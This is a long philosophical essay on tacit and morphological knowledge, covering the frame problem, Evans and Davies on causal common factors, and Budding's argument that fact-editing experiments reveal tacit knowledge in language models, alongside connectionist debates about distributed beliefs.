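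Dennett illustrates the frame problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it sits outside the room ignoring thousands of them.

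The argument for morphological content turns this difficulty into a claim about people:

1. Anything a person believes may turn out to bear on any other question. Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), called belief formation "isotropic" for this reason. Facts about trees can bear on astronomy, for example, because the rings of old trees preserve a record of the sun's past activity.
2. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on features of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity. Fodor called this the "Quinean" feature, after W. V. Quine. Two theories may fit the same observations equally well, but one may require far more changes to everything else a person believes.
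3. A mind that had to make all this information explicit would need to search its beliefs one by one, and to compare them in combination to assess the features of the whole.
4. Nobody has time for such a search.
5. People nevertheless form reasonable beliefs quickly, and these beliefs are sensitive to a great deal of background information.
6. So much of this information affects their beliefs without becoming explicit. It does so through the standing structure of the mind.

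The two features that Fodor described require very different amounts of computation. Suppose that a person has only a million beliefs and can make one check every microsecond. Checking each belief once would take a second, checking every pair would take almost six days, and checking every set of three would take more than five thousand years.

Testing the whole set for consistency is harder still. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considers using a truth table, which has one row for each possible combination of true and false beliefs. Each additional belief doubles the number of rows, so 138 logically independent beliefs need 2<sup>138</sup> rows, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would take about 800,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

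### Do heuristics solve the problem?

Classical theorists can reply that minds never attempt anything like this. Even programs that test consistency rule out large blocks of the table at once instead of going through all of it, and in practice they often solve problems with many thousands of propositions. People can also make do with heuristics, shortcuts that usually work. Someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger may pick the one she has heard of. A search also doesn't have to examine each item in turn. A web search engine can find a page among billions in a fraction of a second because its builders indexed the pages in advance.

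These points weaken the third premise, and they show that Cherniak's number measures the computation required by one particularly bad method. Fodor answered that whether a shortcut is suitable often depends on what else one knows. For example, a person should not go by name recognition if she has heard of a town only because of a nuclear accident there. If she has to work out which shortcut to use, she faces the problem of relevance again.

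But she may not have to work it out. Experience may have taught her to respond to certain cues, so that the memory of the accident automatically blocks the shortcut. This would rescue the reply but concede much to Horgan and Tienson, because what she learned would affect which facts she considers without her representing it. Similarly, the search engine's index embodies assumptions about which words matter, although no entry states them.

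Both sides can therefore accept that a network's structure explains much of how background knowledge guides judgment. They still disagree about how much of that knowledge affects a judgment at once, which depends on how well people actually judge, the subject of the fifth premise. Fodor took science as his model of holistic reasoning, but scientists may need decades, and one another's help, to notice that a fact bears on a theory. Ordinary thinkers often miss such connections altogether. The woman who sees the car may know that her neighbour is in Spain and still expect him to answer the door. A mind that relied on a large set of learned cues would succeed in familiar situations and make mistakes like this. The argument gives good reason to believe that a lot of knowledge guides judgment without being retrieved, but it does not establish that nearly everything a person knows does so.

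### Do networks solve the problem?

Fodor agreed that the frame problem is a serious difficulty for classical theories, but in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) he denied that networks do any better. The same thought can be central to one theory and marginal to another, so a mind must be able to use it in both, with different effects. In a network, he argued, a node's connections determine both its identity and its effects, so it makes no sense to move the same node into a different network and give it a different role.

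This is a strong objection to networks that use a single node for each thought. It is weaker against distributed representations, since the same pattern can occur over the same units while the rest of the network is in a different state. Suppose a unit switches on only when its total input is more than 1.5, and a certain pattern contributes 1. The pattern can't switch the unit on by itself, but it can if another part of the network also contributes 1, so its effect depends on the context. However, Horgan and Tienson need networks to achieve something like sensitivity to the simplicity of a whole theory, and this is still a long way from that.

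Exact consistency checks are no easier for networks than for programs. One pass through a network takes the same number of steps however much the network has learned, which is an advantage over searching a list. But nobody knows how to build a network of manageable size that could test any set of 138 complex statements for consistency in a single pass. A network has to approximate, as a program with heuristics does. Its advantage over such a program, if it has one, is that training may have fitted its approximation to a very large number of past cases.

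Another problem is how a network retains new information. If someone tells Dennett that the turkey is poisoned, a network can represent the news as a pattern of activation, and its existing weights can determine what follows from it. But Dennett will still know about the turkey tomorrow, after the conversation ends. If this knowledge is then part of the landscape, a single remark has reshaped the landscape in the right places without damaging the rest. The training procedures described so far usually need many small corrections to do this. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can apply one new fact to everything it affects.

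Horgan holds that competent human belief formation must rely extensively on morphological content. The frame problem makes that plausible, but "must" is too strong because a combination of good indexes, learned cues and frequent mistakes remains a possible alternative. The argument also does little to show whether the structure contains general principles, since a landscape shaped by thousands of separate cases could satisfy all six steps. Horgan and Mark Timmons further claim that moral principles guide people in this way, a view they call morphological rationalism.

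### Chromatic illumination

Horgan and Potrč also accept a form of evidentialism on which the character of a person's conscious experience settles whether her beliefs are justified. This seems to conflict with the iceberg picture, on which most of the support for a belief never appears in consciousness. They reply that unstated information changes what an experience is like even though the experience does not represent that information, an effect they call chromatic illumination. They could instead have given up evidentialism and said, as reliabilists do, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the process was conscious.

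Potrč compares tacit background knowledge to the coloured light in Toulouse-Lautrec's *At the Moulin Rouge*, which falls on the guests from sources outside the scene. He also uses a joke in which a picture of a knife is captioned "French army knife". A Swiss army knife has blades, a can opener, a nail file and perhaps a corkscrew, but this one has only corkscrews. To find it funny, a person needs to know what a Swiss army knife is, what corkscrews are for and what people say about the French and wine. It may also help to think of French soldiers as more interested in drinking than in fighting, or to remember the defeat of 1940. None of this has to come to mind before she laughs, but getting the joke is still a different experience from seeing a knife with too many corkscrews.

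The joke shows what chromatic illumination is meant to do for a theory of justification. A second woman might see the neighbour's car and have the same explicit thoughts as the first, but know nothing about his habits and only be jumping to a conclusion. If justification depended only on each woman's conscious thoughts, their beliefs would be equally justified. Horgan and Potrč can say that the first woman's experience is different because her background knowledge colours it. In *Attention, Morphological Content and Epistemic Justification* (2011), they add that she cannot be attending to this knowledge, since it never becomes explicit, but that its influence on her experience is not purely unconscious.

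Potrč distinguishes the upper layer of the iceberg from a deeper layer that really is unconscious. Information in the upper layer supplies reasons, and a person appreciates their force without representing them one by one. Anything that rises from the deeper layer seems to her to come from nowhere. One of Potrč's examples seems to belong to the deeper layer, although he presents it as a case of illumination. A young man offers to accompany a young woman and says "begleitigden", which mixes the German words for accompanying and insulting. The thought of insulting her may well explain the slip, but the young man did not appreciate it as a reason for what he said.

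Many philosophers hold that a belief based on seeing or remembering something has a default warrant that does not depend on other beliefs. *Evidentially embedded epistemic entitlement* uses the iceberg picture to develop a different kind of warrant. This warrant is embedded in a person's wider evidence, although not all of its support comes from beliefs.

Background knowledge plausibly changes experience, as in the example of the joke. It is less clear that a person's experience includes an appreciation of her reasons. Many pieces of knowledge could combine to cause a single feeling of amusement, from which she could learn very little about any of them. Prejudice can colour experience too. A man who distrusts a stranger because of the stranger's accent may feel that his judgment is just as well supported as a doctor does when she recognises an illness. Potrč grants that the French army knife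 may draw on prejudice, and he holds more generally that a person can be justified despite biases in her cognitive system. This is consistent with his evidentialism, but it means that a person cannot use chromatic illumination to distinguish knowledge from a prejudice that feels the same.

### How can such content be a cause?

An explicit thought can be a cause in an easily understood way. For example, when Dennett remembers that the turkey is poisoned, the memory makes him put down the knife. Morphological content has no separate state that could come and go as a memory does, so how it can be a cause needs a different explanation.

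*Structural Content*, an article on implicit belief, describes how learning can build information into a system's structure. An animal's learning leaves it with connections that carry information about the environmental conditions that produced them. The animal does not reason with this information, but the connections help to cause its behaviour, together with its active beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires are like rain, which explains why water is moving today, and the connections are like a riverbed, which past water has carved and which explains the direction of the flow.

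That explains how the physical structure can be a cause, but not why its content should matter. If identical connections had come about by accident, they would produce the same behaviour without carrying any information about the past. A defender can answer that real connections have the form they do because of what the animal encountered, so the content explains why a structure that produces this behaviour exists.

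Henderson, Horgan and colleagues (2022), in *The Supervenient Causal Efficacy of Chromatically Illuminated Conscious Experience*, answer the question for conscious thought. Mental features supervene on physical ones if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The background information has no conscious state of its own, but it colours a conscious state that supervenes on a brain state. In the right circumstances, this coloured state can cause what the person thinks and does next, and its colouring contributes to the effect. Henderson and colleagues argue that this is a coherent possibility and can very plausibly happen in human brains, which is weaker than giving evidence that it does. The brain's connections might produce both the colouring and the next thought, and the thought might have been the same without the colouring.

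To find out which piece of information had the effect in the four-unit network, we can leave out Q, train the network again and see what changes. Nobody can do this with one belief in a human brain, but we can compare people. Someone who has never heard of a Swiss army knife will probably not laugh at the joke about the French one, which is good evidence that this knowledge contributes to the joke. But the comparison does not show whether the knowledge has its effect through the same part of the mind's structure each time, or through many separate traces of learning that happen to agree.

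## The view that tacit knowledge is a common cause of many judgments

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine contrasts merely fitting a rule with being guided by it. For Quine, a rule guides a person's behaviour only if it is one of the causes of that behaviour, which requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. A Danish schoolboy who has learned English grammar from a textbook knows the rules and can state them, while most native speakers merely fit them.

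Chomsky and his followers hold that rules guide native speakers too, and that one grammar can be right about a speaker and another wrong, even if both allow exactly the same sentences. Quine asks what could make one of these grammars right and the other wrong.

One answer is that the right rules are those whose structure matches that of the causes inside the person judging. If a single rule covers many of her judgments, a single mechanism should produce them all. This mechanism need not contain a stored sentence, so the answer does not require a mental code. But Horgan and Tienson's landscape does not guarantee a single mechanism, since it could produce the same judgments through many separate traces.

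### A language of one hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave this answer in 1981, using a small invented language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name a stands for John and F means "is bald", so Fa means that John is bald.

Two theories give these 100 sentences the same meanings. The first is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The second, a compositional theory, has 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and the last is the rule that a sentence combining a name and a predicate is true if the predicate applies to the thing the name stands for. Both theories fit a speaker who understands all 100 sentences.

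According to Evans, a speaker tacitly knows that a stands for John if she has a certain disposition. Whenever she tacitly knows what a predicate applies to, and hears it combined with a, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. As a description of behaviour, this adds nothing to the list, since it concerns only her judgments about whole sentences. As Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains, Evans therefore means "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense, as an underlying state that causes the judgments. The two theories then make different claims about her:

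| | The list | The compositional theory |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 100 | 21 |
| Underlying states | 100 | 20 |
| States that help her understand one sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Sentences she loses with one state | 1 | 10 |

Suppose an injury destroys her understanding of a. If the compositional theory is right, she loses the ten sentences that contain a (Fa, Ga, Ha and so on) and keeps the other 90. If she also loses F, she loses nine more sentences, because Fa is already gone, and keeps 81. If the list is right, each sentence depends on its own state, so losing all the sentences with a would take ten separate accidents. If ten sentences were lost at random, the chance that they all shared a name or a predicate would be about one in 870 billion.

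Learning provides similar evidence. A child who has learned that Fa means that John is bald, that Ga means that John is happy, and that Fb means that Harry is bald may immediately understand Gb, which she has never heard. The compositional theory, unlike the list, leads us to expect this.

Evans thought that a good enough neurophysiology would settle which theory describes a speaker. Wright replied that evidence about learning and loss would still come first, because it would determine which neurophysiological theory we accepted. In practice the two kinds of evidence would probably influence each other. Evans's answer to Quine doesn't depend on which comes first, because it requires only that there is a fact about the causes and that we can find evidence of it.

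### Loss, revision and the causes of a judgment

The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case, found by Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal, in which the evidence from loss is misleading. A speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a grid of ten rows and ten columns whose cells are kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. If one kind flows along the rows and the other along the columns, and each row contains the sentences with one name, then a blockage in a row makes her lose the meanings of all ten sentences with that name. She would lose the same ten if she had lost an axiom for the name, but she never had such an axiom, only a list of meanings.

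According to Davies, the problem is that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. If someone shuffled the sentences around the grid, blocking a row would wipe out ten unrelated sentences. He therefore adds a test in which the speaker revises what she knows. Suppose she learns that *a* is Jim's name, not John's. If one state underlies her understanding of the ten sentences containing *a*, a single change corrects her understanding of them all. If she relies on a list instead, she must correct ten entries.

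The same test can separate theories that differ much less, which is the subject of Davies's 1987 paper "Tacit knowledge and semantic theory: can a 5% difference matter?" A third theory for Evans's language has only 20 axioms, because it builds the instruction for combining names with predicates into each predicate's axiom instead of giving it a separate one. Suppose a reform of the language reverses the meaning of every sentence, so that Fa now means that John is not bald. A speaker with one mechanism for combining words has one thing to revise, whereas a speaker with ten predicate mechanisms has ten.

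*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that the addition solves the problem, since someone might invent an equivalent of the nutrients for the case of revision. One could imagine a device attached to the grid that detects any change to an entry and makes the same change along the row. The speaker would then revise all ten sentences together but still look up each one in its own cell.

The device is a common cause of her revisions but not of her judgments. Evans and Davies need a state that operates each time she understands one of the ten sentences, and patterns of learning, loss and revision are only indirect evidence of such a state. Changing one part of the system while it is producing a judgment would give more direct evidence, and researchers routinely do this in artificial networks.

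### Davies's conditions

In 1990 Davies considered neural networks and set out three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding illustrates the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. Words do, so the network meets this condition. A falling stone does not.
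- Causal systematicity requires that, where several steps from input to output form a pattern, one component mediates them all. Davies calls this component a "causal common factor". In the example, one component should lead from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
- Syntactic structure requires that the inputs in a pattern share some physical property, and that this property determines which component processes them. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here. A coin-sorting machine has syntactic structure in this sense if all coins of one value have the same diameter and the diameter determines which chute they fall into.

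A system is causally systematic only relative to a pattern. The network might have one component for all prompts about the Eiffel Tower but no single component for the wider pattern of famous buildings and their countries. The common factor doesn't have to be a readable statement. Budding follows Davies in requiring only that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and leaves open whether the component between them also has a meaning.

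Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network may represent the coffee in "drinking coffee" by a slightly different pattern from the coffee in "a cup of coffee", because the context affects the pattern. If the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing guarantees that they will reach the same component. The network therefore may not be causally systematic, and Davies denied that it has tacit knowledge.

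This criterion puts such a network in the same class as a lookup table, and the 1998 article *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* objects to that result. The objection has some force, because a trained network often gives the right answer for inputs that were not in its training data, which a table cannot do, and a useful criterion should allow for this difference. The article also suggests that an unstated rule might be psychologically real without having any effects of its own. Tacit rules could then be real even if they failed Davies's conditions, but Quine's question would remain unanswered, because a rule with no effects cannot guide anything.

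### Is being close together enough?

Budding proposes a weaker condition for language models, under which inputs with similar meanings need not share an identical property. The model only has to map them to nearby regions of its vector space, where each list of activations is a point, and process them in the same way as a result. She attributes much of this to the embedding layer, which gives similar words similar lists of numbers.

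Davies's own example is easier for a transformer than this suggests. The embedding layer gives the word "coffee" the same list of numbers whatever words surround it, apart from any information about its position in the text. Context changes the list only in later layers, so the inputs do share a property when they enter the network. The weaker condition is needed when two prompts have the same meaning but different words, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Gustave Eiffel's iron tower stands in the city of".

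Two inputs can be close without a model treating them alike. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "Paris" and "Berlin", which share many contexts, probably have similar embeddings, but the model still has to distinguish them. Similarly, a unit that switches on when its input exceeds 1 separates 0.99 from 1.01 but treats 1.01 and 5 alike. Whether a model treats nearby inputs alike depends on what its later layers do with them.

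Giving the same answer to similar inputs does not show that the answers have a common cause. A system could store thousands of prompts with their answers and respond to each new prompt by copying the answer to the closest stored one. It would answer "Paris" to most new wordings of a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, because the closest stored prompts would also be about the Eiffel Tower. If someone deleted one of those prompts, the system would copy the answer from the next closest one, which would still be "Paris". The system would treat similar inputs alike even though no single component was behind all these answers.

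Budding does not claim that closeness is sufficient. It replaces only Davies's condition of syntactic structure, and causal systematicity needs evidence of its own. For this she looks to interventions. Suppose an experimenter changes whatever leads from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris", so that the answer becomes "Rome". The effect on other prompts depends on what was inside the network:

| Prompt | Before | If a shared mechanism changes | If one memorised pair changes |
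|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is located in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

The second row tests whether the cause is common to all the prompts about the tower, and the third tests whether it affects only those prompts. A change that made the network answer "Rome" to every prompt would pass the second row's test but fail the third's.

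### How to find and edit a fact

Budding's main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), who tried to find where a language model stores individual facts and then to rewrite them. They found the location by causal tracing, which goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record all its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the lists of numbers that represent the words for the tower. With enough noise, the model no longer predicts "Paris".
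3. Repeat the noisy run, but set one activation, at one layer and one word, back to the value recorded in the clean run. Measure how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.
4. Do the same for the other layers and words.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.8 in the clean run and 0.1 in the noisy run, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5. That activation recovers 0.4 of the 0.7 that the noise removed, so it carries much of the information the model needs. Meng and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers were important, and suggested that they work as a key-value memory. The key is the pattern that represents the subject, taken here at the last word of "Eiffel Tower", and the value is a pattern that carries what the model has learned about the subject.

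To test this, they changed the weights. Let W be the table of weights that turns keys into values, and k the key for the Eiffel Tower. The experimenters first search for a value v that would make the model answer "Rome". They then need new weights that turn k into v and otherwise change as little as possible. The rank-one edit that achieves this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (u · k)

Here Wk is the value that the old weights produce for k, so v − Wk is the error the edit must correct. The list u determines which connections change. In the simplest version, u is k itself, but Meng and colleagues' method adjusts u using statistics about the keys that ordinary text produces, so that the edit disturbs common keys less. The product u · k is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of u and k, and uᵀ is u written as a row. The edit is called "rank-one" because the whole change is a single column of numbers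 multiplied by a single row.

The small network that stored P and Q shows how this works. It turns P = (1, 1, −1, −1) into (1, −1). Suppose we want it to give (1, 1) instead. The error is (0, 2), so only the second output's weights need to change. With u equal to P, u · k is 4, and the edit adds 2/4 of P to those weights:

- Old weights: (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0)
- Change: (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)
- New weights: (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5)

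For P, the second output is now (0.5 × 1) + (−0.5 × −1) = 1, as intended. The effect on any other input depends on how much it overlaps with P:

| Input | Sum of products with P | Second output before | Second output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (1, 1, −1, −1) | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Close to P: (1, 1, −1, −0.5) | 3.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Halfway: (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q: (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

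The edit carries over to the input close to P, as it should for a paraphrase, and does not affect Q. It also affects the halfway input, which may be an unwanted side effect.

Meng and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in real models. They measured generalisation by testing whether an edit changes the answers to paraphrases of the edited prompt, and specificity by testing whether it leaves unrelated answers alone. According to Budding, generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, but neither was perfect. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model even generated text in which one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it, although how far such edits spread to related facts is a separate question. Budding concludes that the edited part of the network works as "a kind of causal common factor", and that there is preliminary evidence that some language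 models have tacit knowledge.

### Do successful edits reveal a common cause?

The success of the edits shows that prompts about the Eiffel Tower pass through some common point, and that most unrelated prompts do not pass through it in the same way. If the model had memorised each prompt by an entirely separate route, editing one route would not change its responses to the paraphrases.

This is weaker than showing that the old answer, "Paris", had one cause. In the small network, the edit changed the second output for the input close to P because the two inputs overlap, and would have done so whatever had produced the old output. Similarly, a model could have learned "Paris" separately for each of several prompts, in different weights. If the prompts produced similar keys at some layer, an edit at that layer could add a push towards "Rome" for all of them that was strong enough to outweigh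 the separate memories, giving the network a common cause that it did not have before.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated Meng and colleagues' experiments and found that edits worked about as well in other places as in those that causal tracing had picked out. Where tracing locates a fact does not predict where an edit will work best. This result is surprising if tracing finds the component that stores the fact and editing works by rewriting that component. It is much less surprising if an edit can override the stored fact from many places, so the finding is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the running list of activations, so a change that favours "Rome" can enter at different layers and still reach the end.

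Budding considers a different explanation, that the common factor extends over several layers. Neural networks often contain redundant parts, so tracing might find one part of a factor and an edit might work on another. This is also possible, but it makes the claim harder to test. Davies asked whether a single component mediates all the judgments in a pattern. If several layers can each mediate them, there may be no such component, only a group of components that usually produce the same result. A defender could count the whole group as the common factor, but would then need to limit what belongs to it, since any set of judgments has a common cause if the whole network counts as one.

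Distributed storage also makes it hard to say where one factor ends and the next begins. In the small network, no set of weights belongs to P alone, yet the edit changed the answer to P without affecting Q because it changed the weights in a combination to which only P is sensitive. A common factor in a distributed network may therefore be a combination of this kind rather than a part that one could cut out. This helps Davies's account only to the extent that the keys for different subjects are distinct. When they overlap, as in the halfway input, an edit for one subject changes the answers about another, which may be one reason specificity is imperfect.

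Removing information would be a better test than inserting it. If the model relies on a single component to answer "Paris" to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower, disabling that component should make it fail on all of them while still locating the Brandenburg Gate correctly. That would correspond to Evans's speaker losing all the sentences containing "a". If the model failed on only some of the prompts, it would have several partly independent routes to the same answer.

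Even a clear success would establish less than Evans's example does. The ten sentences containing the name a have different meanings, and one state explains them because it contributes the same element to each. Paraphrases about the Eiffel Tower all state the same fact, like several wordings of Evans's sentence Fa. Evidence that one mechanism handles them all would suggest that the model stores the fact independently of its wording, but not yet that a general principle produces verdicts about different cases. To show that, an experimenter would have to change something like the intention principle in moral judgment and find that verdicts about trolleys, surgeons and bombing raids all changed together.

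By November 2025, Budding had extended the argument in a doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* She uses James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to set stricter criteria for a good intervention, and applies them to two methods from the technical literature. She finds convincing but still preliminary evidence that at least one of the methods identifies tacit knowledge. In her earlier article, she suggests that newer models probably have tacit knowledge too, because they perform better than GPT-J, the early model in her example. Better performance is weak evidence for this, however, because a larger model can also memorise more.

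### Is a common cause knowledge?

Wright raises a problem that would remain even if experiments established a common factor. Someone could accept the list of 100 axioms and add only a causal claim, such as that one brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing "a". This would account for what she learns and loses together without mentioning that "a" stands for John. Wright therefore asks why we should describe the state as knowledge of what "a" stands for. The philosopher Alexander Miller answers that a theory is about meaning if it has to deliver the right meanings for whole sentences, whatever its individual axioms mention.

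One of Budding's examples shows why Wright's question matters outside the philosophy of language. Researchers found that an image classifier recognised pictures of horses by a watermark, which happened to appear on all the horse pictures in its training set. Suppose one component of the network produced the answer "horse" for every watermarked picture. Relative to those pictures, the network would meet all of Davies's conditions. Its inputs and outputs stand for something, the horse pictures share a physical property, and that property causes the same component to process them all. But this would not amount to knowledge of what horses look like. To find out what a common factor is about, we need to test cases outside the original pattern, such as a picture of a horse without a watermark and a watermarked picture of a cow.

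Evans used "tacit knowledge" for states that he did not regard as beliefs. He compared them with the state of a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill. Wright contrasts the rat with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. She may avoid it, but she may also keep it from her family, take tiny daily doses to build up resistance, or eat enough to be excused from an unwelcome duty. What she does with this belief depends on what else she believes and wants, whereas the rat's state only makes it avoid the food. Evans thought that a speaker's grasp of an axiom is like the rat's state, because she uses it only to speak and to understand speech, and it does not combine with her beliefs to produce new ones.

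John Campbell objects that some ordinary knowledge is not much use either, such as knowledge of the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that a person can still express this knowledge in many ways, by lying about the plot, keeping quiet or denying it sarcastically, depending on what she wants. She does not seem able to do the same with her knowledge of an axiom about a name unless she comes to know it explicitly.

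*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge "isn't any form of knowledge", because it gives the speaker no reasons and she may lack the concepts needed to express it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* asks why a speaker should have to know the rules that describe her speech, when a cyclist need not know the equations that describe her movements. Davies's conditions only partly answer this. They distinguish a rule that reflects a cause from one that merely describes the result, but meeting them does not make the cause a reason for the speaker. Budding acknowledges the dispute but sets it aside, keeping the word "knowledge" because Davies and AI researchers use it.

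Evans's argument is much stronger for grammar than for other kinds of tacit knowledge. The woman who sees her neighbour's car and concludes that he is at home relies on the fact that he drives to work. She could also use that fact to ask him for a lift, or to guess why he is late when the roads are icy. Language models fall between these two cases. A model can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to answer a question, plan a trip or write a story about a tourist who goes to the wrong city, which is more than the rat can do with its aversion. But Henderson and Horgan require background information to support a belief as well as cause it, and the watermark example shows that a common cause may not provide that support.

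## The view that skilled judgment needs no principles

The accounts described so far disagree about how a mind holds principles, but all allow that principles can guide judgment. Other writers doubt that skilled judgment needs them. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that in some networks nobody can pick out a separate belief as the cause of an answer, so a separate principle could not be the cause either. Paul Churchland, Hubert Dreyfus and Jonathan Dancy hold that competent people judge better than they could by following any set of principles. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that experts share much tacit knowledge by talking with each other, so someone who has only read their publications would miss it.

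### Can a network have separate beliefs?

In everyday explanations we treat beliefs as separate items. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler claim he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. We also assume people can lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues use "propositional modularity" to mean that beliefs are functionally separate states that have meanings and cause behaviour and further beliefs.

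They trained a small network, Network A, that seems to work differently. It classifies sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten are true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six are false, such as "Cats have gills". The network has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each proposition is coded as eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training method, backpropagation, extends error correction to hidden units by working out how much each weight contributed to the error at the output. Training stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true propositions and below 0.1 for the false ones.

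The trained network consists of 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the sums at the hidden and output units. None of these 73 numbers is used only for "Dogs have fur". That proposition switches on eight input units, and "Dogs have paws" switches on six of those eight.

Network B learned the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and no part of the difference stood for the new fact, whereas adding a fact to a database creates one new entry. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a part in a given answer. Both networks also contain the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature at the level of units and weights that could appear in a psychological law about this belief.

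The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two training runs on the same propositions can also produce very different weights if their initial weights differ. But the main point does not depend on the comparison, since the knowledge in Network A is already spread over the whole network.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. They take no position on whether human memory does work this way.

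### Activations, dispositions and genes

Critics answered that the beliefs might be separate in the network's activations, even if not in its weights. Each proposition produces its own pattern of activation over the four hidden units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than these patterns. A person may believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas the network has a pattern only while it processes the matching input, and never has two at once.

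A belief might instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but point out that they all depend on the same weights. They therefore see no way to say that one disposition was active while another was not, as we do with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

They concede that a network might store propositions separately in some way that nobody has noticed, and that this would seriously undermine their argument. The small network that stored P and Q shows how this could happen. Its weights are the sum of two corrections, one for each association. If we subtract the correction for P, both rows of weights become (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), and the network gives (0, 0) for P but still gives (1, 1) for Q. It has lost only the association for P, even though no weight belonged to that association alone.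 We can also say that what the network had learned about P was idle when it answered Q, because removing it does not change that answer.

This works perfectly only because P and Q are orthogonal. The propositions in Network A overlap heavily, so removing one would probably disturb others. Meng and colleagues edited single facts in language models, and most unrelated answers did not change, which suggests that large networks fall somewhere between these two cases.

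Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. She argues that a representation spread over many parts of a network can still have effects, even if no separate part represents a proposition. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Molecular geneticists treat the gene as a separate item that causes the disease, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemical theory. She also mentions a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation.

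Egan goes further and argues that everyday psychology is committed to beliefs causing behaviour, but not to any particular cognitive architecture that realises them, so no discovery about networks could refute it. The comparison with the gene does show that a cause at one level need not be a separate part at a lower level. The broader claim is harder to accept, because if Clouseau used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something in his brain must have been different than if he had used the other. A brain in which no such difference was possible would be a problem for everyday psychology.

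Network A also gave correct answers to two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Both answers fit the principle that cats have whatever dogs have. The network contains no explicit statement of this principle, and two answers are too few to show that the network follows it. But Ramsey and colleagues' argument counts only against treating the principle as a separate item that is sometimes active and sometimes idle, not against using it to describe how the network generalises.

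### Prototypes and expertise

Churchland drew a more positive lesson from networks, namely that people learn moral concepts in the same way that networks learn to classify inputs. During training, inputs that call for the same response tend to produce neighbouring points in the space of hidden activations. The centre of such a cluster is a learned prototype, and the network classifies a new case by where it falls in relation to the clusters. Similarly, a child who has met many examples of cruelty can recognise new ones because they fall in the same region. Any principle she states about cruelty is a rough summary of that region, which may have thousands of dimensions.

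Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, based his view on how people acquire skills. He and his brother Stuart described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows rules about features anyone can recognise, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which is much harder to put into a rule. After thousands of situations, the expert no longer applies rules but sees what to do and does it.

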